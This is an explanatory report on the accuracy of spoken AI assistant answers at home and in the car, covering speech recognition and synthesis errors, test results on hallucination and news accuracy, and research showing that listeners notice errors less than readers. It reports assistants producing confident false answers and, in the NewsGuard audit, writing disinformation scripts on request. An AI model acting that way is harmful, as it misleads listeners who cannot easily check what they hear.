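# Fact-checking spoken AI answers at home and in the car, and the risk of trusting them too much

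## What happens between a spoken question and a spoken answer

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken questions aloud. Siri and Alexa made voice assistants familiar in the 2010s, mostly for timers, music and short lookups. Companies have since built voice assistants on language models, which are AI systems that compose answers by predicting text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all use language models, and people ask factual questions in their voice modes, often when their hands or eyes are busy.

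As of late 2026, these assistants run on phones, on smart speakers and in cars. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* lists phones, the web, desktop computers and CarPlay, Apple's system for using iPhone apps through a car's dashboard. A conversation can continue while the phone is locked. OpenAI also plans a speaker with no screen, available from early 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*.

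It is harder to say how many people ask such assistants for facts. OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, but that figure includes Dictation, which only turns speech into a written prompt. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about a third have a smart speaker and about four in ten use chatbots to search for information. None of these figures measures how many people ask a factual question aloud and hear the answer.

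In a hypothetical case, a driver whose battery won't last a long evening trip asks an assistant whether a charging station on the route is open all night. The assistant says yes without hesitation. The answer depends on both time and place, and OpenAI's help page advises users to check answers that depend on either.

### The chain

The older of the two common designs, which engineers call a cascade, runs three programs in sequence. A speech recogniser transcribes the question. A language model writes a reply, sometimes after a web search, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. ChatGPT's original voice mode worked this way. Deepgram, a company that sells speech recognition, warns developers that the recogniser can mishear, the language model can make things up, and the synthesiser can mispronounce words.

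Recognisers tend to do worse on names than on other words, and the driver's question depends on a name. In the 2010s, Siri had trouble with the names of small local businesses, and Apple's *Finding Local Destinations with Siri’s Regionally Specific Language Models for Speech Recognition* addressed this by giving the recogniser the user's location. Recognisers still struggle with names. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft on recordings of US speakers saying street names, and the models got 44 percent of them wrong on average. The researchers also calculated how far from their destinations the mistakes would send people, and the distances were twice as large for speakers whose main language was not English. Street names are a hard test, so the 44 percent figure is not an error rate for whole questions.

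Overall accuracy figures hide errors in names because names make up so few of the words. In the English dictation tests of *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), they were 183 of 10,776 words. The recogniser with the largest gap wrote names correctly 9.7 percentage points less often than other words, but this added only about 0.2 points to its overall error rate. Much of the gap came from messages that people whispered or spoke near a running fan. On quiet recordings, the gap was too small to establish with this test. Conditions in a car at motorway speed are closer to the fan recordings than to the quiet ones.

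Some recognition errors are obvious because they produce nonsense. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), a study of spontaneous speech by young British men, includes a case where "he's getting towards his thirties" was transcribed as "it's going to all just us that". A wrong town name is harder to spot. If the driver says Morton and the recogniser writes Norton, the language model receives text with nothing to mark the name as an error. Transcription also loses tone and pacing, as Uberti and Malkani (2026) point out in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, so the model gets no sign that the driver mumbled the name.

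The language model then replies to whatever the transcript contains. Without a web search, it can rely only on what it learned in training, which may not include a station's change of hours last spring. It can still produce a fluent yes when asked whether the station is open all night. If the station closes at ten, that answer is a hallucination, a false statement that a language model produces in the same plausible form as a true one.

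When the software searches the web, it fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input. This helps, but a page may be out of date, describe another station run by the same operator, or give the shop's hours instead of the chargers'.

A written reply to the driver's question could come with a link to the operator, a list of nearby stations with their hours, and the date of the last update. Developers of voice products tell the model to leave these out. The sample instructions from LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents, rule out lists, tables and other complex formatting, and set a default length of one to three sentences. Deepgram recommends one or two sentences, and bans formatting because a synthesiser reads the asterisks that mark bold type as "star star". This advice is sensible, since tables are hard to follow when read aloud, but it removes most of what a reader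 would use to check the answer, including other search results, some of which may disagree.

Speech synthesis, the last step, can also change the content of an answer. *SpeechSplice* (Kurihara, Ukita and colleagues, 2026) reports that synthesisers based on language models frequently mispronounce names and numerals, and *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) describes repeated, skipped or invented words as common in them. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) ran 12 voice systems through simulated customer-service calls and scored how faithfully the audio carried the intended content. Eleven of the 12 scored above 0.95 out of 1. The failures clustered on codes made of letters and digits, where a caller can't tell from the context that a character is wrong. Synthesis might therefore corrupt an access code for the charger, though it will usually leave a plain yes intact.

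### One model that listens and speaks

The newer design replaces the three programs with a single model that takes in audio and produces audio, with no written transcript in between. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) describes a move towards such models in recent systems, because they respond faster and keep information that a transcript would lose. Some systems are hybrids, in which a model takes in audio but writes text for a separate synthesiser.

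It is unsettled whether a single model mishears less than a chain. In tests by Bogavelli and colleagues, the chains' average task completion rate fell by 10 points when callers had a French accent, and by 19 when an accent was combined with coffee-shop noise. The single models' average stayed within 5 points even with both. But those products also differ in many ways besides their design. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) made a stricter comparison between two speech models and chains that used the same language model. One of the two behaved almost exactly like its chain, and the chains did better in background noise. The speech models retained tone of voice internally but did not use it.

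A model can also fail to give a fact when asked aloud, even if it can give that fact in reply to a typed question. *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research model learned 14,267 facts from text alone. The model then answered 92 percent of typed questions about them correctly, but 15 percent when a synthetic voice asked the same questions. Training on the facts without any speech made this a deliberately hard case.

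Since July 2026, OpenAI has used two models to answer spoken questions. A voice model called GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time, runs the conversation and hands questions that need a search or longer reasoning to a stronger model in the background. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that the combination answered 75.2 percent of questions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, compared with 0.7 percent for OpenAI's previous single voice model.

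The driver cannot hear whether the voice model handed the question to the reasoning model behind it, because the same voice delivers the answers of both. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the voice models as less capable than the reasoning model. OpenAI's developer guide *Prompting GPT-Live* warns that a remark like "I'm checking that" does not confirm that any background work has started, and its template includes an instruction not to guess the result while waiting.

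When a search does run, its result still passes through the voice model. OpenAI's guide to delegation explains that the voice model's training leads it to paraphrase the text it receives for speaking. Each paraphrase is another chance to drop a qualification, so that "open all night except Sundays" becomes "open all night". Citations and files go to the application in a separate data stream, so a developer can show them on a screen, but they are not spoken.

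Brückner tested GPT-Live-1 for Parloa, which makes voice agents for businesses, and described the results in *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?* (2026). The model could capture a booking code correctly and make it available to other software, but still say it back wrong.

### What the listener can get wrong

Overreliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. For example, a driver is told that a station is open, believes it, and arrives at eleven to find that it closed at ten. Underreliance means rejecting an AI answer that is right, as when the station is open but the driver doubts the answer and goes twenty minutes out of the way to another. A driver who believes every answer or doubts every answer avoids one of these errors but risks the other, because they aren't judging each answer.

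One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking and thinking for oneself. For example, the driver passes a sign showing the closing time but carries on because the assistant said yes.

An assistant is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives its answer about each of a hundred stations as 70 percent certain, about seventy of those answers should be right. A driver could use a calibrated figure to judge how worthwhile it is to check an answer, but a plain "yes" doesn't include one.

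### What checking an answer takes

To check a spoken "yes", a driver has to notice that it may be wrong, remember its exact wording, find an independent source, and compare the two.

Errors are somewhat easier to notice on a page than in speech. A false sentence looks as good in print as a true one, but a reader can go back over it and may see another result beside it, such as "closes 22:00". A listener hears the answer once, in order. Bogavelli and colleagues mark down long-winded replies in their scoring because phone callers cannot skim or reread. The driver has nothing to look at, so any doubt has to come from prior knowledge or from something odd in the answer itself.

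The exact wording of an answer matters. "The site is open all night" and "the chargers are open all night" are different claims if the site is a supermarket car park that cuts the power at eleven. Someone who hears the answer has to remember which was said, because there is no page to check. Some products offer a transcript as a partial remedy. ChatGPT's Live option shows its replies as text while it speaks them, and keeps the conversation for later. OpenAI cautions that the transcript may not exactly match what either side said. According to Uberti and Malkani, the software infers from the audio who is speaking and revises the newest message as more speech arrives. The transcript is still far better than memory for someone who is free to look at it.

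A page helps most with finding an independent source, because a link is a tap away. A link to the page that the assistant used lets the driver check only whether the assistant reported it correctly. To find out whether the page itself is right, the driver needs a second source, such as the operator's phone line. By voice alone, it is easy to ask the assistant again, but that is not an independent check, and a second yes may just repeat the first mistake. Asking again can still expose an unstable system. When Brückner repeated parts of a speech-understanding test with the same recordings and settings, about one item in five switched between right and wrong.

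Comparing the two statements is simple on a screen, where they can appear side by side. A driver who hears them has to remember one while listening to the other, and notice a difference as small as "site" versus "chargers". If the driver can't stop to look anything up, the first independent source may be the sign at the station, and by then the car has less charge left to reach another station.

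## How often the answers are wrong

In 2026, testers published error rates for AI answers ranging from 0 to 92 percent. Some of that spread reflects real differences between AI models, but much of it comes from which questions the testers chose and what they counted as an error.

Most of the large tests use typed questions. Their results are still relevant to spoken answers because a language model composes the answer in both cases, though speech adds further errors.

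### General facts, without a search

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions about business, health, law, software, the humanities and the sciences. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a test of what models can recall from training, so they answer without search tools.

The "hallucination rate" in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it answered partially or declined to answer. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer, not how often it is wrong overall.

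Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, gave wrong answers to 59 percent of the questions it didn't get right. If the model got 60 of 100 questions right, a number assumed here for simplicity, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and give a partial answer or none to about 16. It would therefore be wrong on about 24 percent of all the questions, not 59 percent.

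Based on the published rankings, Astra gets between 12 and 25 percent of all questions wrong. It came second for accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which gets 79 percent of the questions right, and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which gets 58 percent. The 12 percent figure assumes that Astra is as accurate as Claude, and the 25 percent figure assumes that it is only as accurate as Gemini.

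Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the same calculation can be done for other models. The figures for the two Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The "wrong" column, Opus's accuracy and Fable's hallucination rate are calculated from the published numbers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
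|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60% (assumed) | 24% | 16% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable and Astra have almost the same hallucination rate, but if Astra's assumed accuracy is right, Fable is wrong half as often because it knows more of the answers and so guesses less. Argon is hardly ever wrong, but it fails to give a full answer to half the questions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. For example, a driver who hears "I don't know" can phone the station before setting out, instead of making a wasted trip because of a wrong "yes".

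Someone who has just heard an answer knows the assistant did not decline, so the relevant figure is the share of given answers that are wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, this is about 4 percent for Argon, 7 percent for Carbon, 13 percent for Fable and, on the same assumption as before, 28 percent for Astra.

All of these results come from hard questions answered without web access, so they probably overstate how often an assistant with a search tool gets everyday facts wrong. The models also ran at high or maximum effort, and Carbon's hallucination rate is 11 percent at high effort but 4 percent at medium. When Artificial Analysis published the October results, Google had released Carbon and Argon only to selected users.

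Models have improved quickly on this test. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. Fable's net score is now 67, even though the company revised the test to remove questions that had become too easy.

### News

News answers can go wrong in more ways than simple factual answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025, is a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters. In late May and early June that year, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

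The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers, but factual accuracy was only one of the kinds of issue they looked for. The most common was sourcing, at 31 percent, which included problems such as citing a page that didn't support the claim or citing nothing at all. Gemini raised the overall figure, with significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of its answers.

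Twenty percent of the answers had significant accuracy problems, with rates for the four assistants ranging from 18 to 22 percent. For a person who hears an answer without sources, 20 percent is the more relevant number. It may be a little low, because the journalists also found that 14 percent of answers left out important context, and an omission can mislead a listener as easily as a wrong date.

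The rate depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The assistants did worst on stories that changed quickly or had complicated timelines. But they also had trouble with some simple questions, and 18 percent of answers to "Is Türkiye in the EU?" had a significant issue.

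Many of the factual errors were old facts presented as current ones. When asked in May 2025 who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one answer, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on an article from 2006. An answer to the driver's question about a charging station could be out of date in the same way.

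The study also found mistakes about the law. Perplexity said Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor expressly permits it. Gemini said a change in British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the change applied to selling and supplying them. Both answers are plausible and easy to say aloud. Because these examples come from a study of news, they don't give an error rate for legal questions.

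One reason to treat the EBU's figures with some care is that the raters worked for organisations whose journalism the assistants use, and the EBU is campaigning for publishers to have more control over that use. The testers also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Few ordinary users do this, and it may have made sourcing errors more likely. These points don't explain basic factual errors, such as naming the wrong Pope.

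The models tested are also old by now. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Results were already improving at the time. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and between the two rounds the share of its answers with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51 to 37 percent. The share with significant accuracy issues fell less, from 31 to 25 percent. The second round had only 237 BBC answers, so a change of that size could partly be chance.

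More recent tests of news answers have focused on false stories that are already circulating. In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested 11 chatbots on 10 such claims. The chatbots repeated them more than 28 percent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

A test in July 2026 was more encouraging. NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each. One was a neutral question about whether the story was true, and the other assumed it was. They put these 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

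NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the body and reached the right conclusion. Answers that did only some of this were labelled "muddled" and counted as failures. The failure rate of a quarter therefore includes muddled answers and doesn't measure how often the chatbots endorsed propaganda.

Answers that state a false claim and qualify it only later would be worse in speech. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to a French magazine that had never published it. The answer included a warning that the story lacked official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. A spoken reply of one to three sentences could easily repeat the story without the warning.

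NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, and counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed most often, though Google's summaries debunked most of the stories and Microsoft Bing's did not. A driver who distrusts the assistant and pulls over to search may therefore read one of those summaries instead.

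Google objected that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use. That is a fair point about the error rate, and it applies to all of NewsGuard's work. NewsGuard tests chatbots only on false stories, and most questions people ask aren't meant to mislead, so its results don't show how often chatbots get everyday questions wrong.

Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whose work NPR describes, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. He studies political falsehoods, but a similar problem may arise when someone asks about a rural charging station whose only web page is rarely updated.

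Even an answer based on good pages can include claims that those pages don't support. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. A small share of these claims were fabricated. The rest lacked a citation and may well have been true.

### False claims put to voice products

NewsGuard has also tested voice assistants. For *Risky AI* (February 2026), Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl tried 20 false claims on ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Alexa+, the version of Amazon's assistant built on language models. Five claims were about health, five about US politics and five about world news, and the other five came from foreign disinformation campaigns.

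The test used three prompts for each claim, for a total of 60 prompts per product. The first was a neutral question about whether the claim was true. The second was a leading question, which treated the claim as true and requested details. The third was a request for a script that presented the claim as fact, as a propagandist might. An answer failed if it repeated the claim as true, and passed if it corrected the claim or simply avoided the question.

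Overall, ChatGPT Voice failed 22 percent of the time, Gemini Live 23 percent, and Alexa+ never. The breakdown by type of prompt gives a very different picture of the risk to an ordinary listener:

| Type of prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leading question | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Request for a false script | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
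| Total | 13 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

NewsGuard's article is inconsistent about the figures in the third row. Its opening gives 45 percent for ChatGPT and 50 percent for Gemini, and a later paragraph reverses them. NewsGuard's chart, reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*, shows 50 percent for ChatGPT and 45 percent for Gemini, which is the only order that fits the totals of 13 and 14.

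Most of the failures came from requests for scripts containing a falsehood. For instance, ChatGPT and Gemini both produced a radio-style segment falsely claiming that children of Ukrainian oligarchs had died in a fire at a Swiss ski resort. This is a problem for whoever hears the recording later, but it has little to do with a driver who asks a sincere question. Excluding the script requests, ChatGPT failed on 3 of 40 prompts and Gemini on 5 of 40.

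ChatGPT and Gemini each failed on one of 20 neutral questions, the kind closest to what the driver asks. That is 5 percent, but with so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 25 percent.

Alexa+'s perfect score is also limited evidence because the sample was small. On neutral questions, it beat each of the others by only one answer. Its clear advantage was in refusing to write false scripts. That is valuable, but a product with a firm rule against such scripts can still get simple facts wrong, such as opening hours.

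Blachez and colleagues suggest that access to accurate news sources can prevent false claims. An Amazon vice president, Leila Rouhi, told them that Alexa+ draws on partnerships with the Associated Press, Reuters, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *Forbes* and more than 200 local US newspapers. Those partnerships could help with false news stories. But Rouhi also credited safeguards throughout the product, and the audit could not test the two separately. The researchers note that none of the three companies discloses enough about its system to explain the differences.

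Error rates also varied by topic. Gemini repeated foreign disinformation in response to 6 of 15 prompts, and ChatGPT in response to 5 of 15. On health claims, Gemini failed on 1 of 15 prompts and ChatGPT on none. The health claims were well-known falsehoods, such as that the hepatitis B vaccine is unsafe, so the results don't show how reliably either assistant would answer a question about, say, the right dose of a medicine.

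### Questions people ask at home

Unlike NewsGuard, which wrote its own questions, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) studied questions people asked at home. For *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, they placed Amazon smart speakers in 15 homes for four weeks, with participants aged 66 to 94. A recorder beside each speaker switched on whenever Alexa did and kept running for ten seconds afterwards to capture the person's reaction.

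The researchers collected 2,552 exchanges, each one request and one response. About 25 percent of them went wrong. Among the 414 requests for information, 176 (42.5 percent) went wrong. The error rate had not clearly fallen by the fourth week, even though the participants had had plenty of practice by then.

These figures include much more than wrong answers. Sometimes the error was the user's, as when people called the device "Alexis". Alexa sometimes failed to detect the request, or detected it and did nothing. In 130 cases it replied with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I don't know about that." Silence and apologies inconvenience people but don't mislead them.

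Three of the study's categories could more easily include misleading replies. In 204 cases, Alexa transcribed the request correctly but misinterpreted what the person wanted. In another 40 it transcribed the words wrongly, and in 29 it captured only part of them. These 273 exchanges are about 11 percent of the total. The rate of misleading answers is lower than that, because the 273 include failures such as a reminder that kept ringing after someone had said "I took my medicine".

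In another respect the study's figures are too low, because none of its error categories covers a reply that fits the question but is false. If someone asked when a pharmacy closed and Alexa gave an outdated closing time, the exchange could count as a success.

One participant encountered two such errors while trying to learn about Joe Biden's parents. When he asked about "Joe Biden's family", the recogniser transcribed it as "virus family", and Alexa described the virus that causes Mayaro fever, citing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was obviously not an answer. When he later asked where Joe Biden's father had been educated, Alexa told him where Joe Biden had been educated. That reply would be easy to accept because it was true and on nearly the right subject, although Alexa introduced it with "This might answer your question".

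Participants noticed about 80 percent of the breakdowns, but only about a quarter of the errors were corrected at the next attempt. Attempts to correct a misunderstanding often led to new ones.

The study is unusual in having results for everyday subjects:

| Subject of question | Questions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Specific places | 14 | 64% |
| Local information | 52 | 60% |
| Health | 43 | 56% |
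| Entertainment | 98 | 29% |
| Food and drink | 37 | 22% |
| Travel | 9 | 11% |

The travel figure is based on one failure in nine questions, so it means very little. The figure for local information is more reliable, and that category is the closest to the driver's question. Its error rate may be high because each local question is different. The researchers found that Alexa answered common requests, such as those for sports results, better than the many questions that people ask only once.

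Most of the exchanges in the study were with the older Alexa, which did not use a large language model to write its replies. In the last two weeks, participants could also use the speaker to talk to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Of 64 exchanges with ChatGPT, 69 percent succeeded, compared with 57 percent of the questions put to Alexa. Participants chose what to ask each system, so ChatGPT may have done better partly because it got easier questions.

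Current assistants are probably much better at working out what a person means, because language models handle loosely worded requests well. Mahmood and colleagues point to earlier evidence that these models can also work around some speech recognition errors. But an assistant that rarely replies "I don't know that one" can give a plausible wrong answer where the failure would once have been obvious. This shift is already visible on news questions, where the assistants in the EBU study refused to answer only 17 of 3,113.

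### The same question, typed and spoken

A chatbot that gives good answers on a screen may give worse ones in voice mode, mainly because the voice mode may use a different model and the system may mishear the question.

For a long time, ChatGPT's voice mode used an older model than the text version. When the app came to CarPlay in April 2026, the technology news site Thurrott reported that voice conversations ran on GPT-4o for paying users until they reached a daily limit, and then on GPT-4o mini, the smaller model that free users always got. GPT-4o was the model that free users got for typed questions in the EBU's test of mid-2025. By January 2026, NewsGuard was testing GPT-5.2 in the text version, so drivers using the new CarPlay app heard answers from a model well behind the one that answered typed questions.

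This has since changed, at least for OpenAI, because GPT-Live can hand questions to a stronger model. The gap should be much smaller for the questions it hands over, but the less capable voice model still answers the rest.

Google's best results may not carry over to speech either. According to Artificial Analysis, the Gemini 4 models with the low hallucination rates accept spoken input but produce only text. Their low rates are evidence about Gemini Live only if it uses one of those models at a similar setting.

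The best way to compare the accuracy of spoken and written answers would be to ask the same product the same questions by voice and by text. An early study came fairly close. Grace Hong and colleagues at Stanford asked several voice assistants whether people should be screened for 11 types of cancer, and compared the spoken replies with the web pages that the assistants offered. Stanford HAI's *Are Voice Assistants a Reliable Source of Health Information?* (2021) reports that the top three web results gave an accurate screening age about 60 to 70 percent of the time. Spoken answers were accurate 64 percent of the time for Google Assistant and 45 percent for Microsoft's Cortana.

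With Cortana, someone who only listened got worse information than someone who read the results. Alexa mostly replied that it didn't know, and Siri tended to show web pages without saying anything useful. Hong notes that experts disagree about the right age for some screenings, so some of the "errors" may have been defensible. These assistants worked so differently from today's that the percentages are only of historical interest. Comparing spoken answers with on-screen results is still useful, because it separates what an assistant found from what it said.

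Evidence about newer systems comes from more artificial tests. The research model that learned facts only from text failed on most spoken questions about them, so a model can be much less accurate on spoken questions than on written ones. We can't infer from this how large the gap is in ChatGPT or Gemini, because their developers also train them on speech.

How often a recogniser mishears depends on the words. In the older adults' homes, Alexa transcribed the wrong words or caught only part of the request in 69 of 2,552 exchanges, which is less than 3 percent. When Zhou and colleagues tested recognisers on spoken street names, the recognisers got 44 percent wrong. Many requests at home are for the weather or a timer, which leave little to get wrong. The driver's question is harder because the recogniser has to get a name right.

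A rough calculation shows how the errors combine. If the recogniser gets the station's name right 90 percent of the time, and the assistant answers correctly 90 percent of the time when it has the right name, the driver gets a correct answer about the right station 81 percent of the time. Both 90 percent figures are invented for the example. The share of correct answers will be a little higher, because looking up the wrong station can still produce the right answer by luck. For example, the assistant might look up Norton instead of Morton when both are open all night.

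### Why the rates can't be averaged

Combining all these results into a typical error rate of perhaps 20 percent would be meaningless, because the tests define errors differently. If a voice assistant replies "I don't know", it passes NewsGuard's audit, fails in the study by Mahmood and colleagues, and gets a lower hallucination rate in the AA-Omniscience test. The EBU's journalists marked down answers for poor sourcing even when the facts were right.

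Two measures with the same name can give very different results. OpenAI published its own hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra when it released the model in September 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that the figure on the announcement page changed from 4.2 percent to 2 percent within a few hours. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2 to 9.4 percent in the same edit. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform.

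That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience of 51 percent for Astra and 92 percent for the older model. Both companies found a large improvement, but OpenAI's page alone would lead a reader to think that Astra almost never makes things up, while Artificial Analysis's page would suggest that it does so half the time.

Revising a test can change a model's result. At the end of September, Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 15 percent in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A month later, on the revised set of questions, its rate was 4 percent, while GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51 to 50 percent. The revision affected the two models differently, so no fixed correction would convert old results into new ones.

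An average would also need to reflect the mix of questions people ask. If an assistant is wrong on 2 percent of easy questions and 24 percent of hard ones, it is wrong about 4 percent of the time when nine questions in ten are easy, and about 22 percent of the time when nine in ten are hard. Test designers choose hard questions because a test that every model passes can't be used to rank them, and NewsGuard chooses claims that it knows to be false. Neither selection is based on what people ask an assistant in the kitchen or on the motorway.

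Finally, the products change faster than researchers can study them. The EBU published its results about five months after collecting the answers. Between early September and mid-November 2026, OpenAI's flagship went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and its hallucination rate on the revised AA-Omniscience questions rose from 50 to 59 percent. This means the newer model is more likely to give a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. It may not give more wrong answers overall, because it may also get more questions right.

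## Why errors are harder to notice by ear than on a page

Whatever the true error rate is, some wrong answers will reach the driver, who has to notice them. In experiments that gave people the same answers in speech and in text, listeners missed more errors than readers. The difference was modest, and readers also missed many errors.

### What listening takes away

Readers can slow down when a sentence puzzles them, but listeners have to keep up with the speaker. An article from the University of Delaware explains that a listener's brain has to split a continuous stream of sound into words, connect them to meanings, and remember what it has just heard. Someone who stops to think about one sentence may miss the next.

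Being unable to reread an answer matters most when noticing an error requires comparing two parts of it. Suppose the assistant says that the chargers are open all night, then adds that they are in a supermarket car park whose gates close at ten. The driver has to spot the conflict from memory. *Hearing or Reading*, by the media researcher Sonja Utz, describes a similar example from an experiment, in which a passage listed the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then said that about 80 percent of patients don't have the typical symptoms. People noticed contradictions like this less often when they heard them than when they read them.

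Poor memory for speech does not fully explain why errors are harder to notice by ear. Geipel and Keysar (2022), in *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, cite research in which people remembered short sequences, such as strings of digits, better after hearing them than after reading them. The driver might be able to repeat both sentences about the car park without having noticed that they conflict. Attention may be part of the problem, since Geipel and Keysar also cite studies in which people's minds wandered more when listening to a story than when reading it.

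Listeners also don't usually get the other search results (Gaiser and Utz, *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, 2024). They can't see how a website looks, which people use to judge its quality (*Understanding voice‐based information uncertainty*, 2023). Warnings are also harder to attach to speech. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026), a paper on fact-checking podcasts and other audio, notes that a written post can carry a label, whereas audio persuades people as they listen.

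### The same answers, heard and read

Gaiser and Utz tested the effect of hearing an answer in two online experiments, with 399 and 398 people living in Germany. They told participants to expect results from a new product called Yoursearch. For some, it was a smart speaker with Alexa's voice, and for others, it was a search engine that showed the same wording in a single text snippet.

Each participant got six answers, on topics such as the dangers of e-cigarettes, the number of bones in the body and what to do on meeting a wolf. Three of the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed the wolf. The researchers also varied whether an answer cited a reputable source (such as a public authority), a weaker one (such as a lifestyle magazine) or none. Participants rated how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was from 1 to 7.

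Listeners found the answers more credible overall, by 5.66 to 5.44 in the first experiment and 5.75 to 5.54 in the second. A gap of 0.2 points is small, and extra belief does no harm when an answer is right. The more important result is how far the ratings fell when the answer was wrong:

| | Accurate answers | Inaccurate answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, read | 5.79 | 5.16 | 0.63 |
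| Experiment 1, heard | 5.79 | 5.48 | 0.31 |
| Experiment 2, read | 5.84 | 5.24 | 0.60 |
| Experiment 2, heard | 5.94 | 5.56 | 0.38 |

The last column shows discernment, or how much more credible people find accurate information than inaccurate information. Zero would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. Hearing the answers halved discernment in the first experiment and reduced it by more than a third in the second. Nearly all of the difference came from the false answers, since listeners and readers rated the true ones similarly.

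Readers were not good at noticing errors either. They gave the false answers an average rating of more than 5 out of 7. But like the listeners, they got only one result, to keep the two formats comparable. The experiments therefore did not test how much a full list of results would have helped.

The findings on sources are less clear. In the first experiment, readers rated unsourced answers 5.37, about the same as answers from a weak source (5.30) and lower than those from a reputable one (5.65). Listeners also rated answers from a weak source lower than those from a reputable one (5.40 versus 5.80), but they rated unsourced answers 5.79, so they didn't seem to mind when an answer had no source.

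In the second experiment, listeners again rated unsourced answers as highly as well-sourced ones (5.91 and 5.81), but this time readers did too (5.58 and 5.60). Gaiser and Utz report that the effect of the source no longer differed significantly between speech and text. Their table of estimates for that experiment contradicts this report by listing a significant difference for missing sources. The result for listeners is safer to rely on because it was the same in both experiments.

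People who were less interested in the topic were better at spotting errors, the opposite of what Gaiser and Utz had predicted. Gaiser and Utz suggest that interested participants may have skimmed answers they thought they already knew, while the others put more effort into unfamiliar material because they wanted to do well in the study. A driver who badly needs a charger has more at stake than someone in an online experiment, so this result may not apply to drivers in that situation.

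### Speech, typing text and a plain page

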